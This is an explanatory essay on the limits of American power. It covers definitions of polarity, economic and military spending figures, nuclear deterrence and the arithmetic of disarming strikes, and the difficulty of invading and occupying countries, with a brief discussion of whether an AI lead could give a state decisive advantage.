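# Why the United States does not dominate the world, and what would make an AI advantage different

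## What dominance means and how far ahead the United States is

The United States is the most powerful country in the world by most measures. It has the largest economy at market exchange rates, it spends more on its armed forces than any other state, and most of the world's richest countries are its allies. Yet it regularly fails to get what it wants. It cannot dictate to China or Russia, and much weaker states such as North Korea, Iran and Afghanistan have defied it for years. Scholars of international relations attribute this gap between strength and control to causes including the threat of nuclear retaliation, the difficulty of conquering and holding territory, and rivals' efforts to catch up. Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in the subject because some writers expect that a country with a large enough lead in AI could escape these limits.

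People disagree about whether the United States dominates the world partly because they mean different things by "dominance". It can mean having the most resources, leading an international order, or being able to impose outcomes on others. Good evidence for one of these can be poor evidence for another.

### Resources, leadership and control

Polarity is the number of states whose resources put them in the top rank. One such state makes the world unipolar, two make it bipolar, and several make it multipolar. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth give the conventional test for a pole in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*. The state must have an especially large share of the resources that states use to pursue their ends, and it must excel in every component of capability: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military strength and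 competent institutions. The threshold is relative. A system is unipolar if one state's resources clearly put it in a class by itself, whatever it achieves with them, and the paper accepts that even such a state may not get the outcomes it prefers.

Hegemony is a political relationship in which one state leads an international order whose rules other states largely accept. In the World Economic Forum's *What's the nature of American power?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye noted that some observers equate hegemony with empire, some with setting the rules and some with holding the most resources. Victorian Britain would not qualify under the last definition, because in 1870 it ranked third in the world in both output and military spending. An order can continue after its leader steps back. In the *Foreign Affairs* exchange *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), the former Singaporean diplomat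 Bilahari Kausikan gives the example of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. After the United States withdrew, Japan organised a successor agreement among the remaining members, and China has applied to join it.

Dominance in the strict sense is the ability to impose outcomes on every other state, including great powers, with losses the dominant state is willing to accept. The political scientist Samuel Huntington came close to this definition in 1999 when he defined unipolarity. He wrote that the superpower in a unipolar system could settle important international issues alone, and no combination of other states could stop it. The United States could not do this, so by his definition the world was not unipolar. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth replied in *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002) that critics like Huntington had changed the standard,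 since nobody would have thought of applying this one to any earlier leading state. Their complaint is fair as far as the word "unipolar" goes, but Huntington's standard is the relevant one for understanding why American strength has not turned into control.

### From 1945 to China's rise

After the Second World War the United States produced nearly half of the world's output, because the war had devastated many other economies. According to Nye, its share had returned to the pre-war level of about a quarter by 1970. Even at its height, this economic lead did not give the United States control over events abroad. The Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons and put down revolts in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, communists took power in China, Cuba and half of Vietnam, and the Korean War ended in a stalemate. Nye calls the American position in those years a "half-hegemony", because the American-led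 order covered less than half of the world and the Soviet Union balanced it militarily.

The columnist Charles Krauthammer announced a "unipolar moment" in *Foreign Affairs* at the turn of 1991, some months before the Soviet Union dissolved. He meant that one pole remained. Layne (2006) recalls that he and Kenneth Waltz, the theorist most closely associated with polarity, predicted that new great powers would quickly bring back multipolarity. That had not happened by 2002, when the American economy was twice the size of the next largest, Japan's, and Brooks and Wohlforth calculated that the United States was about to spend more on defence than the next 15 to 20 countries combined.

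China then narrowed the gap with the United States. In 2009, according to Ikenberry and colleagues, China had 7.4% of world output at market exchange rates and 7% of world military spending. It now has about 17% and 12%. The American share of output also rose, from 23.3% to about 26%, so China's gains at market rates came out of the shares of other countries. The American share of military spending fell from 43% to 33%.

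China's own intelligence agency once predicted that Chinese capabilities in 2020 would be between a third and a little over half of the American level, an estimate Brooks and Wohlforth cited in 2002. Chinese military spending in 2025 was 35% of the American figure, which is within that range, but Chinese output at market exchange rates is about 65% of American output, well above it.

### The current figures

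The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reports national output on two scales, and which country has the largest economy depends on the scale used. The output shares in the table are based on the IMF's October 2025 projections for 2026. Kovalenko's *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP* and two StatisticsTimes pages, *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026) and *United States vs EU economy* (2026), reproduce these projections. The military figures come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026), whose numbers for China and Russia are estimates.

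| | Share of world output, market rates, 2026 | Share of world output, purchasing power parity, 2026 | Military spending, 2025 (share of world total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.7% ($31.8 trillion) | 14.5% | $954 billion (33%) |
| China | 16.7% ($20.7 trillion) | 19.8% | $336 billion (12%) |
| Russia | 2.0% ($2.5 trillion) | 3.4% | $190 billion (6.6%) |
| European Union | 18.2% ($22.5 trillion) | 13.8% | at least $425 billion (15%) |

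SIPRI publishes no total for the European Union (EU). The 13 EU members among its 40 largest military spenders spent $425 billion between them, so the EU total is somewhat higher. China is stronger in manufacturing than on any measure in the table. According to official Chinese statistics cited by Kausikan, it accounted for about 30% of world manufacturing output in 2021, well above its share of total world output on either scale.

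Market rates convert each currency into dollars at the price traders pay for it. Purchasing power parity (PPP) uses the rate at which a common basket of goods would cost the same everywhere. Rents, haircuts and labour are much cheaper in China than in the United States, so a sum in yuan buys more at home than its dollar value suggests, and PPP corrects for that. The American figure is the same on both scales because the dollar is the reference currency, but almost every other economy is larger at PPP. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126 trillion at market rates and $223 trillion at PPP, so the American share is smaller at PPP. China's output roughly doubles at PPP. According to StatisticsTimes, it is $11.2 trillion below American output at market rates and $11.7 trillion above it at PPP.

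Market rates and PPP are suited to measuring different things. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) weights the growth rates of country groups by PPP but adds up their trade and payments balances at market rates. It makes sense to use both scales for power too. A government pays its soldiers, shipyard workers and engineers at local prices, so PPP is the better guide to how many of them it can afford. It pays for imported oil, foreign machinery and foreign bases at market rates. SIPRI's figures use market rates throughout, so they probably understate the size of the forces that China and Russia get for their money.

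American military spending fell by 7.5% in real terms in 2025, from 3.2 times Chinese spending to 2.8 times. According to SIPRI, the main reason was a sharp cut in military aid to other countries, chiefly because the United States approved no new supplementary funds for Ukraine. SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor, so American spending on its own forces fell by much less than 7.5%, if it fell at all. The longer trend is more informative, and the American share of world military spending has declined steadily since 2020.

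The share of output that each country spends on its military also matters. In 2025, the United States spent 3.1%, China 1.7% and Russia 7.5%. China could nearly double its share before it matched the American one, while Russia has far less room to spend more.

### Whether the world is still unipolar

Brooks and Wohlforth have defended the idea of American unipolarity for more than two decades, but in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016) they called the concept "totally inadequate" for assessing how the American position had changed since 1991. The term indicates only whether a state has passed a threshold, so it can't show that a leading state's lead has narrowed. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), they wrote that the "total unipolarity" of the 1990s had given way to "partial unipolarity". They conceded that the United States had become less dominant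 over 20 years but argued that it remained safely at the top.

Their argument against multipolarity is that a multipolar world needs at least three roughly matched states at the top, and the third-ranked country, whether that is India, Japan, Germany or Russia, is far behind both the United States and China.

Bipolarity is harder to rule out, and they admit that output and military spending make it look plausible. They consider both measures outdated because modern power depends on technologies that are difficult to copy, so they use other indicators. Among the world's 2,000 largest companies, American firms took the largest share of profits in 74% of sectors and Chinese firms in 11%. In high technology, the American profit share was 53% and the Chinese share 6%. Foreigners paid the United States about $125 billion a year to use its intellectual property, and paid China less than a tenth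 of that. For military strength, they count 13 kinds of system that allow a state to control the open sea, the air and space worldwide, from nuclear submarines to heavy transport aircraft. China had less than 20% of the American level in eight of them, and more than a third in only two. They also see little serious balancing, in which states arm, form alliances or obstruct a stronger state to limit its power.

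In *The End of the American Era* (2023), Joshua Shifrinson, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, agrees that the United States is the most powerful country but denies that this makes the world unipolar. He objects above all to the requirement that a country be roughly as strong as the leading state to count as a pole. Historians count Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union as great powers, although each was far weaker than the leading state of its day. He argues that they were poles because they could influence the calculations of other leading states in peacetime and make a good showing against them in war. Nuclear weapons, a diverse economy and a favourable location all help a country meet that standard, but raw totals of output or spending don't measure these advantages.

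Shifrinson applies the same reasoning to technology. He argues that a great power needs enough equipment of adequate quality. Austria-Hungary and Russia were great powers in 1914 although they were backward by the standards of the time, and the Soviet Union was one although its technology overall never came close to America's. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and now makes many of the chips that run the world economy, so the American lead might not be decisive in a war. Shifrinson also cites American policy. Officials and experts in Washington argue that the country can no longer meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and the government is courting India and Japan against China. He argues that the United States would not need to court them if it alone dominated the world.

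*Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* (2023) calls this critique largely semantic. If a pole is any state that can influence the great powers and fight well against them, then Ukraine is a pole, and Iran and North Korea have been poles since the 1990s. China and Russia would have qualified even when everyone agreed that American preeminence was unprecedented. By that standard every system in history is multipolar, so polarity could not explain why international politics changes. Brooks and Wohlforth accept Shifrinson's description of the constraints on the United States and agree that they are tougher than in the 1990s, but consider the stakes modest by historical standards. Even if Russia kept around a fifth of Ukraine and China acquired Taiwan, they argue, neither would be transformed as a power.

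The rejoinder works against Shifrinson's definition as he words it, but is less effective in defending Brooks and Wohlforth's own. A test that requires a pole to excel in every component of capability has trouble with the Soviet Union, the only Cold War pole besides the United States that everybody accepts. Ikenberry and colleagues (Wohlforth among them) acknowledge that analysts used to debate whether the Soviet Union qualified. Brooks and Wohlforth can answer that the Soviet army was a true peer in a way that China's is not, but that depends on which resources matter most, which is what Shifrinson disputes.

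The choice of indicators is open to the same doubt. Profit shares are a good sign of who owns valuable technology but a weaker sign of who could replace lost ships and missiles in a long war, where China's share of manufacturing would matter more. The count of 13 systems measures the ability to operate worldwide, but the most likely fight with China would be near its coast, in waters that Brooks and Wohlforth themselves describe as fiercely contested.

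Other critics in the same exchange would change what counts as a pole. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, argues in *Foreign Affairs* that the EU should count as one because its economy is close to China's in size and its defence spending is comparable. The newer figures strengthen her case, since at market rates the EU now exceeds China on both. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that the EU is a major force in trade and regulation but has no unified defence and no central body that can decide quickly for all its members. Their argument is stronger, because resources that more than two dozen governments control separately provide less power than the same resources would give a single state.

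Kausikan treats polarity as partly a matter of perception. He says countries see more options than they used to and act on them, while the United States remains their primary partner. *America Is Too Scared of the Multipolar World*, published in *Foreign Policy*, predicts either a bipolar world or a "lopsided" multipolar one with the United States first among unequal powers.

The United States is not dominant in the strict sense and never has been. None of these writers claims that it can impose its will on China or Russia. Even Brooks and Wohlforth, the firmest believers in American primacy among them, say that no country has ever been able to win against all others in every contingency without much of a fight. If dominance means having the most resources, the United States leads in output at market exchange rates and in military spending, but has lost first place in output at PPP. If it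 means leading an order, the United States leads a large one that excludes its main rivals.

### Gross and net power

Output and military spending are gross figures, which don't subtract what a country must use up to keep going. The political scientist Michael Beckley argues that they therefore overstate the power of poor countries with large populations, and he would subtract three kinds of cost. Production costs are the inputs an economy uses to generate its output, and they are high where firms are inefficient. Welfare costs are what it takes to feed, house, educate and care for the population. Security costs are what the state spends on policing its own people and guarding its borders. Only the remainder is available for competing with other states. The standard example is Qing China, which had a vast population and one of the largest economies in the world in the mid-nineteenth century,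 but lost both Opium Wars to Britain.

Nobody publishes national accounts in this form, so Beckley multiplies a country's output by its output per person as a shortcut. Output stands for size and output per person for efficiency. The product equals output squared divided by population, so China's score is lowered by its population of about 1.4 billion, compared with about 340 million in the United States. At market exchange rates, the US score is nearly ten times China's. At PPP, where China has the larger economy, the US score is still a little over twice China's.

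The direction of this correction is convincing, but its size is less so. The theory does not imply that costs grow exactly as the formula assumes, and a result that moves from two to ten depending on the exchange rate is imprecise. Governments can also limit their populations' consumption to fund the military. The Soviet Union spent more than a tenth of its output on defence throughout the Cold War and kept up militarily with a much richer rival. Net power measures what a state has left to spend on a contest, not what it would need to spend to make a nuclear-armed opponent give way.

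AI could add to net power in a way that population growth does not. A country that ran more AI systems would in effect have more workers, without having to feed, school or police them. It would have to pay for electricity and for compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. How far this could go depends partly on whether developers reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though definitions vary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to enable complete world domination. That is dominance in the strict sense, and a bigger economy would not be enough to achieve it. The United States had nearly half of the world's output after 1945 and still had to coexist with the Soviet Union.

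## Nuclear retaliation as a limit on superior force

Nuclear weapons are the main reason the United States cannot impose its will on Russia or China by force. A country that can destroy American cities in response to an attack can refuse American demands, however far behind it is in money, ships or aircraft. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the bomb. That is the closest any state has come to holding a decisive weapon alone, and even then the United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union.

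### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, counts 6 in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. The historian David Rosenberg, working from declassified records, gives lower figures of 2, 9, 13 and 50 for the years up to 1948. The bombs are hard to count because the stockpile was largely components. When the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of the weapons, reported to President Truman in April 1947, it probably had parts for seven bombs and had not fully assembled any of them. Norris, Cochran and Arkin date the start of mass production to March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

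Delivering the bombs was also hard. The B-29 bomber could not fly from the United States to Moscow and back, so an attack depended on bases in places such as Britain. In mid-1948 the air force had only about 30 aircraft adapted to carry atomic bombs, and the longer-range B-36 was just entering service. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the existing war plan's atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% and might kill 2.7 million people. It concluded that the attacks would not force a surrender or seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance into Western Europe.

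That army was already in the middle of Germany, while the United States had cut its own forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years of the war's end. In *Unrest Assured*, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro argues that Soviet conventional superiority in Eurasia balanced American power, so he does not count this period as unipolar.

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's bomb programme before it became dangerous. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Truman's government rejected preventive war, partly on moral grounds. NSC 68, a strategy paper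 of April 1950, also argued against it on military grounds, judging that an American first strike would not make the Soviet leadership surrender and that the Soviet army could still dominate most or all of Eurasia afterwards.

The shortage of bombs explains only part of this restraint. If numbers had been the only obstacle, American leverage should have grown with the stockpile. Gartner counts 369 weapons in 1950, yet China, which had none, sent its army against American troops in Korea that autumn. Secrecy may also have weakened American threats. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained in 1949 that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. But secrecy could equally have led Soviet leaders to overestimate the arsenal.

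The Soviet army's position in Europe is the more convincing explanation. The Soviet Union could not retaliate with atomic weapons, but it could retaliate by occupying the countries the United States most wanted to protect. The Berlin crisis fits this account. In June 1948 Soviet forces blocked the land routes to the western sectors of the city, and the United States sent B-29s to Britain as a warning. The blockade lasted almost eleven months, but Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city. The American bomb may well have discouraged them from going further, but it did not make them back down quickly.

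### How a second strike works

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, and having the bomb does not guarantee it. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued against the common belief that thermonuclear weapons on both sides had made nuclear war extremely unlikely. As Narang and Sagan summarise his argument in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, the United States would have to spend heavily and think hard to be sure that it could retaliate after a Soviet surprise attack.

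To retaliate, a country needs some of its weapons to survive the attack. One way to make that likely is to put missiles on submarines, which hide in the ocean. The missiles' long range lets a submarine stay far from the enemy's coast, so an attacker has a huge area to search. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the United States has 14 such submarines, of which about 12 are assigned missiles at any time. With 20 missiles and an average of four or five warheads on each, a single American submarine at sea carries around 80 to 100 warheads.

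Mobile launchers carry missiles on large vehicles that can leave their garrisons and disperse. An attacker has to find each one and hit it before it moves again. Silos are visible from space, so an attacker knows exactly where they are, but their concrete and steel protect the missiles inside. The United States keeps 400 land-based missiles in silos, each missile with one warhead, so an enemy would have to use at least 400 warheads to destroy the same number. Empty silos can serve as decoys if the attacker can't tell which ones hold missiles.

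A country that detects an attack early enough can launch even its vulnerable missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target. The US Department of Defense believes that China is moving towards this posture. According to the department, as reported by Kristensen and Korda, Chinese satellites can detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground radars would then probably confirm the alert. The United States and Russia also rely on two independent methods of detection, because a false alarm could lead to nuclear war.

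The surviving weapons are useless unless somebody can order their use. An attacker might therefore target leaders and communications, so nuclear states prepare spare command posts, airborne relays and advance written instructions. British prime ministers, for example, write letters for submarine commanders to open if the government no longer exists. Once launched, the missiles must get through whatever defences remain to reach their targets. An attacker can try to interfere at any of these steps, including by missile defence or cyber operations.

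### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker tries to destroy an arsenal of 600 warheads, slightly fewer than China has, and has a probability *p* of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 600 × (1 − *p*) warheads survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*⁶⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
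|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 0.24% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |
| 99.998% | 0.01 | 99% |

Even an extraordinarily successful attack, with a 99% chance of destroying each enemy warhead, would leave at least one warhead more than 99% of the time. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.998% chance of destroying each one, or roughly one failure in 60,000.

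The assumption that warheads survive independently of one another may well fail. One submarine carries dozens of warheads, so they survive or sink together. A single mistake in the attacker's intelligence could spare an entire class of mobile launchers, and a few minutes of extra warning could save most of the missiles in silos. But a successful attack on the command system could stop the defender from firing any surviving weapon.

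Such shared causes change the odds a great deal. In an extreme case, the attack has a 99% chance of destroying all 600 warheads and a 1% chance of destroying none. Each warhead still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, and an average of six still survive, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.24% to 99%. Correlation can therefore make a perfect strike much more likely, though a failure would be far more disastrous. An attacker would also have trouble knowing the odds, because nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent.

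The number of surviving warheads needed to deter an attack depends on what the attacker stands to gain. In 1959 the British prime minister Harold Macmillan thought that eight bombs would be the end of Britain, according to the review *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (2021). The Belgian political scientist Tom Sauer argues in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough to deter the United States, because he can hardly imagine an American interest worth the loss of a major city. One weapon might not deter a leader who expected to be attacked anyway. But when a government is deciding whether to coerce a rival in peacetime, it's hard to think of a demand that would justify losing even one city.

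### Lieber and Press on an American first strike

In *The End of MAD?* (2006), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that this kind of deterrence is weaker than it looks. They argued that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy", the ability to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

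Lieber and Press chose Russia as the hardest test because it had the largest arsenal after the American one. They used the same kind of exchange model that Cold War analysts had used to show that a disarming strike was impossible. The model assigns American warheads to Russian silos, garrisons, submarine bases and airfields, and estimates the chance of destroying each target from the accuracy, explosive power and reliability of the weapons. The crucial assumption was surprise, because Lieber and Press thought that a strike on an alerted Russian force would probably fail. At Russia's peacetime level of alert, most submarines would be in port and most mobile missiles in their garrisons. In the model, an American strike under those conditions could destroy the entire Russian long-range arsenal.

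Critics disputed both Lieber and Press's inputs and what they concluded from the result. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, objected in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) that Russia had never expected its bombers to survive an attack, so their vulnerability was not a sign of decline. Safranchuk (2006) reported the view among Russian experts that Lieber and Press had exaggerated the decay of Russia's arsenal and early-warning system.

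The model dates from the Cold War, when analysts mostly used such models to ask whether their own side's weapons would survive an attack. A cautious defender assumes that the enemy's missiles will work well, but a cautious attacker has to assume that its own may work badly. The result therefore shows that Russia had serious reason to worry about its forces in 2006, but not that an American president could have been confident of success. Even a small chance of failure would have put many cities at risk.

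Lieber and Press (2017) later broadened their argument from one year's balance to a lasting trend. They argue that the computer revolution has undermined the two main methods of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening and concealment. More accurate missiles threaten silos, while better remote sensing makes mobile launchers and submarines easier to find. They estimate that an American land-based warhead had about a 54% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 74% chance in 2017. For submarine-launched warheads, the chance rose from 9% to 80%. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War, which leaves an attacker with fewer targets. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* puts the peak of the American stockpile at 31,255 warheads in 1967. It has since fallen to 3,700.

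These gains are large, but they fall well short of the certainty that a disarming strike requires. If each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target and failures are independent, an attacker would have to aim seven warheads at each target to raise that chance to 99.998%. Against 600 targets, the attacker would need 4,200 warheads, more than the whole American stockpile. In practice there would be fewer targets, since one missile can carry several warheads and one storage site can hold many. But neither more warheads nor better accuracy helps against a launcher or submarine that the attacker has not found. Concealment is therefore the more important half of the argument, and whether AI-assisted tracking could defeat it is a separate question.

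The attacker would also have to use nuclear weapons on a large scale. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, compare the most powerful American conventional bomb, which explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, with the smallest American nuclear weapon, at about 300 tons. A conventional bomb must hit a hardened target directly to destroy it, while a nuclear weapon can miss by some distance. A conventional attack would therefore be much more likely to leave part of the arsenal intact.

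Lieber and Press themselves accept that better counterforce, meaning attacks aimed at an opponent's nuclear weapons, does not solve the problem. They write that many countries, given enough time and motivation, could make their forces much more likely to survive such attacks. Any claim of lasting dominance has to account for this, because a vulnerable rival can build more missiles, send more submarines to sea or launch on warning.

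### Chinese and Russian arsenals today

China has greatly enlarged its nuclear arsenal since 2006. That year, Lieber and Press called its nuclear modernisation glacial and expected the balance to keep moving in America's favour. Sauer estimated that China had 80 to 130 nuclear weapons, only about 30 of which could be used at intercontinental range, and predicted that neither China nor Russia would do much to close the gap with the United States. Kristensen and Korda now estimate the Chinese stockpile at about 620 warheads. This growth contradicts both predictions, but it does not show how far China was responding to American counterforce.

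| Estimated warheads, January 2026 | Deployed | Stored | Usable stockpile | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | none | 620 |

These estimates by Kristensen and Korda are somewhat uncertain. They have become more so since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, because the treaty had provided official data on both countries' deployments. The United States leads in military spending but not in nuclear warheads, since the Russian stockpile is slightly larger.

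China's ability to retaliate is harder to judge. It still stores most of its warheads separately from their missiles, which would make them more vulnerable to a surprise attack than the total suggests. But it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields, and its submarines, some of which may carry nuclear weapons, now patrol almost continuously. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would equal about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile. For deterrence, that ratio matters less than whether a few dozen warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets.

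American strategists disagree about whether to resist this change. Under a "damage limitation" policy, the United States would build enough counterforce and missile defence to reduce the harm that China could do in a war, even if some warheads got through. Glaser and Fetter (2016), in *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, recommend against this policy because China could offset much of the effort and the competition would increase pressure to escalate in a crisis. Lieber and Press favour strong counterforce capabilities because deterrence may fail, and they argue that the United States would then be better off with them.

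### Whether superiority helps in a crisis

A country that cannot carry out a disarming strike could still benefit from having more or better nuclear weapons, because opponents who would suffer more in a war might give way in disputes. Jeffrey Lantis, another participant in the 2007 exchange, saw little sign of this. He pointed out that the United States had been unable to slow China's military modernisation or stop the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, despite its complete nuclear superiority over the latter two.

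In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force unless another changed its behaviour. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. They explain this by the limited usefulness of nuclear weapons for coercion. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing territory, and using one over a limited dispute would have such serious consequences for the attacker that the target has reason to doubt the threat. Nuclear retaliation is believable when a state is defending its own survival, because the stakes are much higher.

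In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to achieve its aims. He explains this through brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of a war that neither wants until one backs down. A state that would suffer less in such a war can accept a higher risk, so it can hold out longer. On this view, superiority matters even when both sides can retaliate, because losing ten cities is much worse than losing one.

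The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Sechser and Fuhrmann study explicit demands, including those made to states without nuclear weapons, while Kroenig studies crises in which both sides have them and counts a successful defence of the status quo as a win. His sample is small, and it counts each confrontation once for each side, so the number of independent cases is smaller still. States with larger arsenals also often have other advantages. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the United States had much stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and it secretly agreed to withdraw its missiles from Turkey. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data may miss cases in which a country gave way before anyone made an explicit threat.

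Kroenig's evidence makes it plausible that nuclear superiority improves a state's odds of prevailing in some crises. But better odds fall far short of the ability to impose outcomes, and a nuclear state that loses a dispute over one issue does not come under its rival's control.

Conventional superiority can even increase the risk of nuclear use. Lieber and Press (2016) argue that leaders who are losing a conventional war to the United States may expect prison or death, and could use nuclear weapons to force a halt. The American-led NATO alliance planned to do the same against the Soviet Union from the mid-1960s, when it believed it would lose a conventional war in Europe. The threat of nuclear use gives even a small nuclear power some protection against invasion, if its weapons can survive long enough to be used.

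Monteiro accordingly classifies other states by whether they can deter the United States. He places North Korea in the same category as China, despite China's far greater resources, because both have nuclear weapons. He lists four wars that the United States fought against other states in the two decades after the Cold War, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. None of the governments it fought had nuclear weapons.

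## Distance, defence and occupation

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and the United States could defeat the regular armed forces of nearly all of them, but controlling them would be much harder. Its forces would have to cross an ocean, fight where the defender is strongest, and then stay in large enough numbers to govern people who may not want them there.

### Water and distance

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer calls the difficulty of invading by sea "the stopping power of water". Only armies can take and hold territory, and an army is at its weakest when it lands on a hostile shore. It arrives in small groups with few heavy weapons, on ships that the defender can sink, while the defender brings up reinforcements by road and rail. Mearsheimer concludes that, without clear nuclear superiority, a state can hope to dominate its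 own region, as the United States dominates the Americas, but not the world.

The Normandy landings of 1944 are a weak counterexample to his argument, because most of the German army was fighting the Soviet Union and the Allies controlled the air and had a nearby base in Britain. Water is much less of an obstacle when a friendly country opens its ports. The United States could move about half a million troops to the Gulf before the 1991 war with Iraq because Saudi Arabia let them in.

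The economist Kenneth Boulding modelled the effect of distance in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). A country has strength *H* at home and loses *s* for every thousand miles its forces travel, so at a distance of *d* thousand miles its strength is *H* − *sd*. Suppose one country has a home strength of 100 and loses 10 per thousand miles. At 7,000 miles it has 30 left, so a rival with a home strength of 40 is stronger on its own soil. To overpower that rival there, the distant country would need a home strength of more than 110.

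These numbers are invented. Nobody has measured *s* for a real country, and it varies with the task. Boulding thought that aircraft and missiles were reducing the loss of strength with distance, and for bombing he was largely right. In June 2025 American bombers flew from Missouri to Iran and back without landing. Garrisons, fuel and spare parts are much harder to move, and overseas bases help only while host governments allow their use.

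### Command of the commons and contested zones

In *Command of the Commons* (2003), Barry Posen, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguished what American forces can do from what they cannot. The commons are the open sea, space, and the air above about 15,000 feet. The United States commands them in the sense that it gets far more military use out of them than anyone else, can threaten to deny them to others, and would win a fight over them. This lets it move forces around the world and strike targets almost anywhere.

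Posen calls the remaining areas "contested zones". They include coastal waters, the air below 15,000 feet, and land where fighters can hide, such as cities, mountains and jungle. Weaker opponents do much better there because they usually care more about the outcome than the United States does, know the ground, and have plenty of men of fighting age. They can also use mines, anti-ship missiles and shoulder-fired missiles, which cost far less than the ships and aircraft they threaten. In 1991, Iraqi mines damaged two American warships off Kuwait, and the planned amphibious landing never took place.

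China is a much harder case than Iraq was. It has strong air defences and thousands of missiles that can reach American and allied forces in the western Pacific. The United States could still use its command of the open ocean to interfere with Chinese trade, but that command is weakest near the Chinese coast.

### How many people an occupation needs

Military planners often assume that an occupying force needs 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. The figure goes back to RAND analyst James Quinlivan, who compared past operations in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995). Britain had about 20 per 1,000 in Malaya in the 1950s and in Northern Ireland. In 2006 the US Army and Marine Corps put the same figure in their counterinsurgency manual as a common minimum, while warning that the ratio needed depends on the situation.

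The table applies the ratio to four countries and compares the result with the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty in the American armed forces.

| | Population | Force at 20 per 1,000 | Multiple of US active-duty strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.4 billion | 28 million | 22 |
| Russia | 144 million | 2.9 million | 2.2 |
| Iran | about 90 million | 1.8 million | 1.4 |
| North Korea | 26 million | 520,000 | 0.4 |

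These multiples are too low in one respect. Many of the 1.3 million are sailors or aircrew, and an army needs two or three soldiers for each one in the field so that they can rest and train between tours.

The evidence for the ratio is weak. Quinlivan did not derive it from a large sample of successes and failures, and the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, who examined 171 counterinsurgency campaigns in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011), found no sign of a threshold at 20 per 1,000. The ratio also counts police and local recruits as well as foreign soldiers, so an occupier with many local allies needs to send far fewer of its own people.

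History contains large exceptions in both directions. The United States could occupy Japan after 1945 with about five soldiers per 1,000 people because the Japanese government had surrendered and told its people to cooperate. Around 1900, Britain ruled nearly 300 million people in India with some 75,000 British soldiers and twice as many Indian ones. In South Vietnam, American and South Vietnamese forces together numbered roughly 80 per 1,000 people and still lost, although many of them were fighting the regular North Vietnamese army rather than policing villages.

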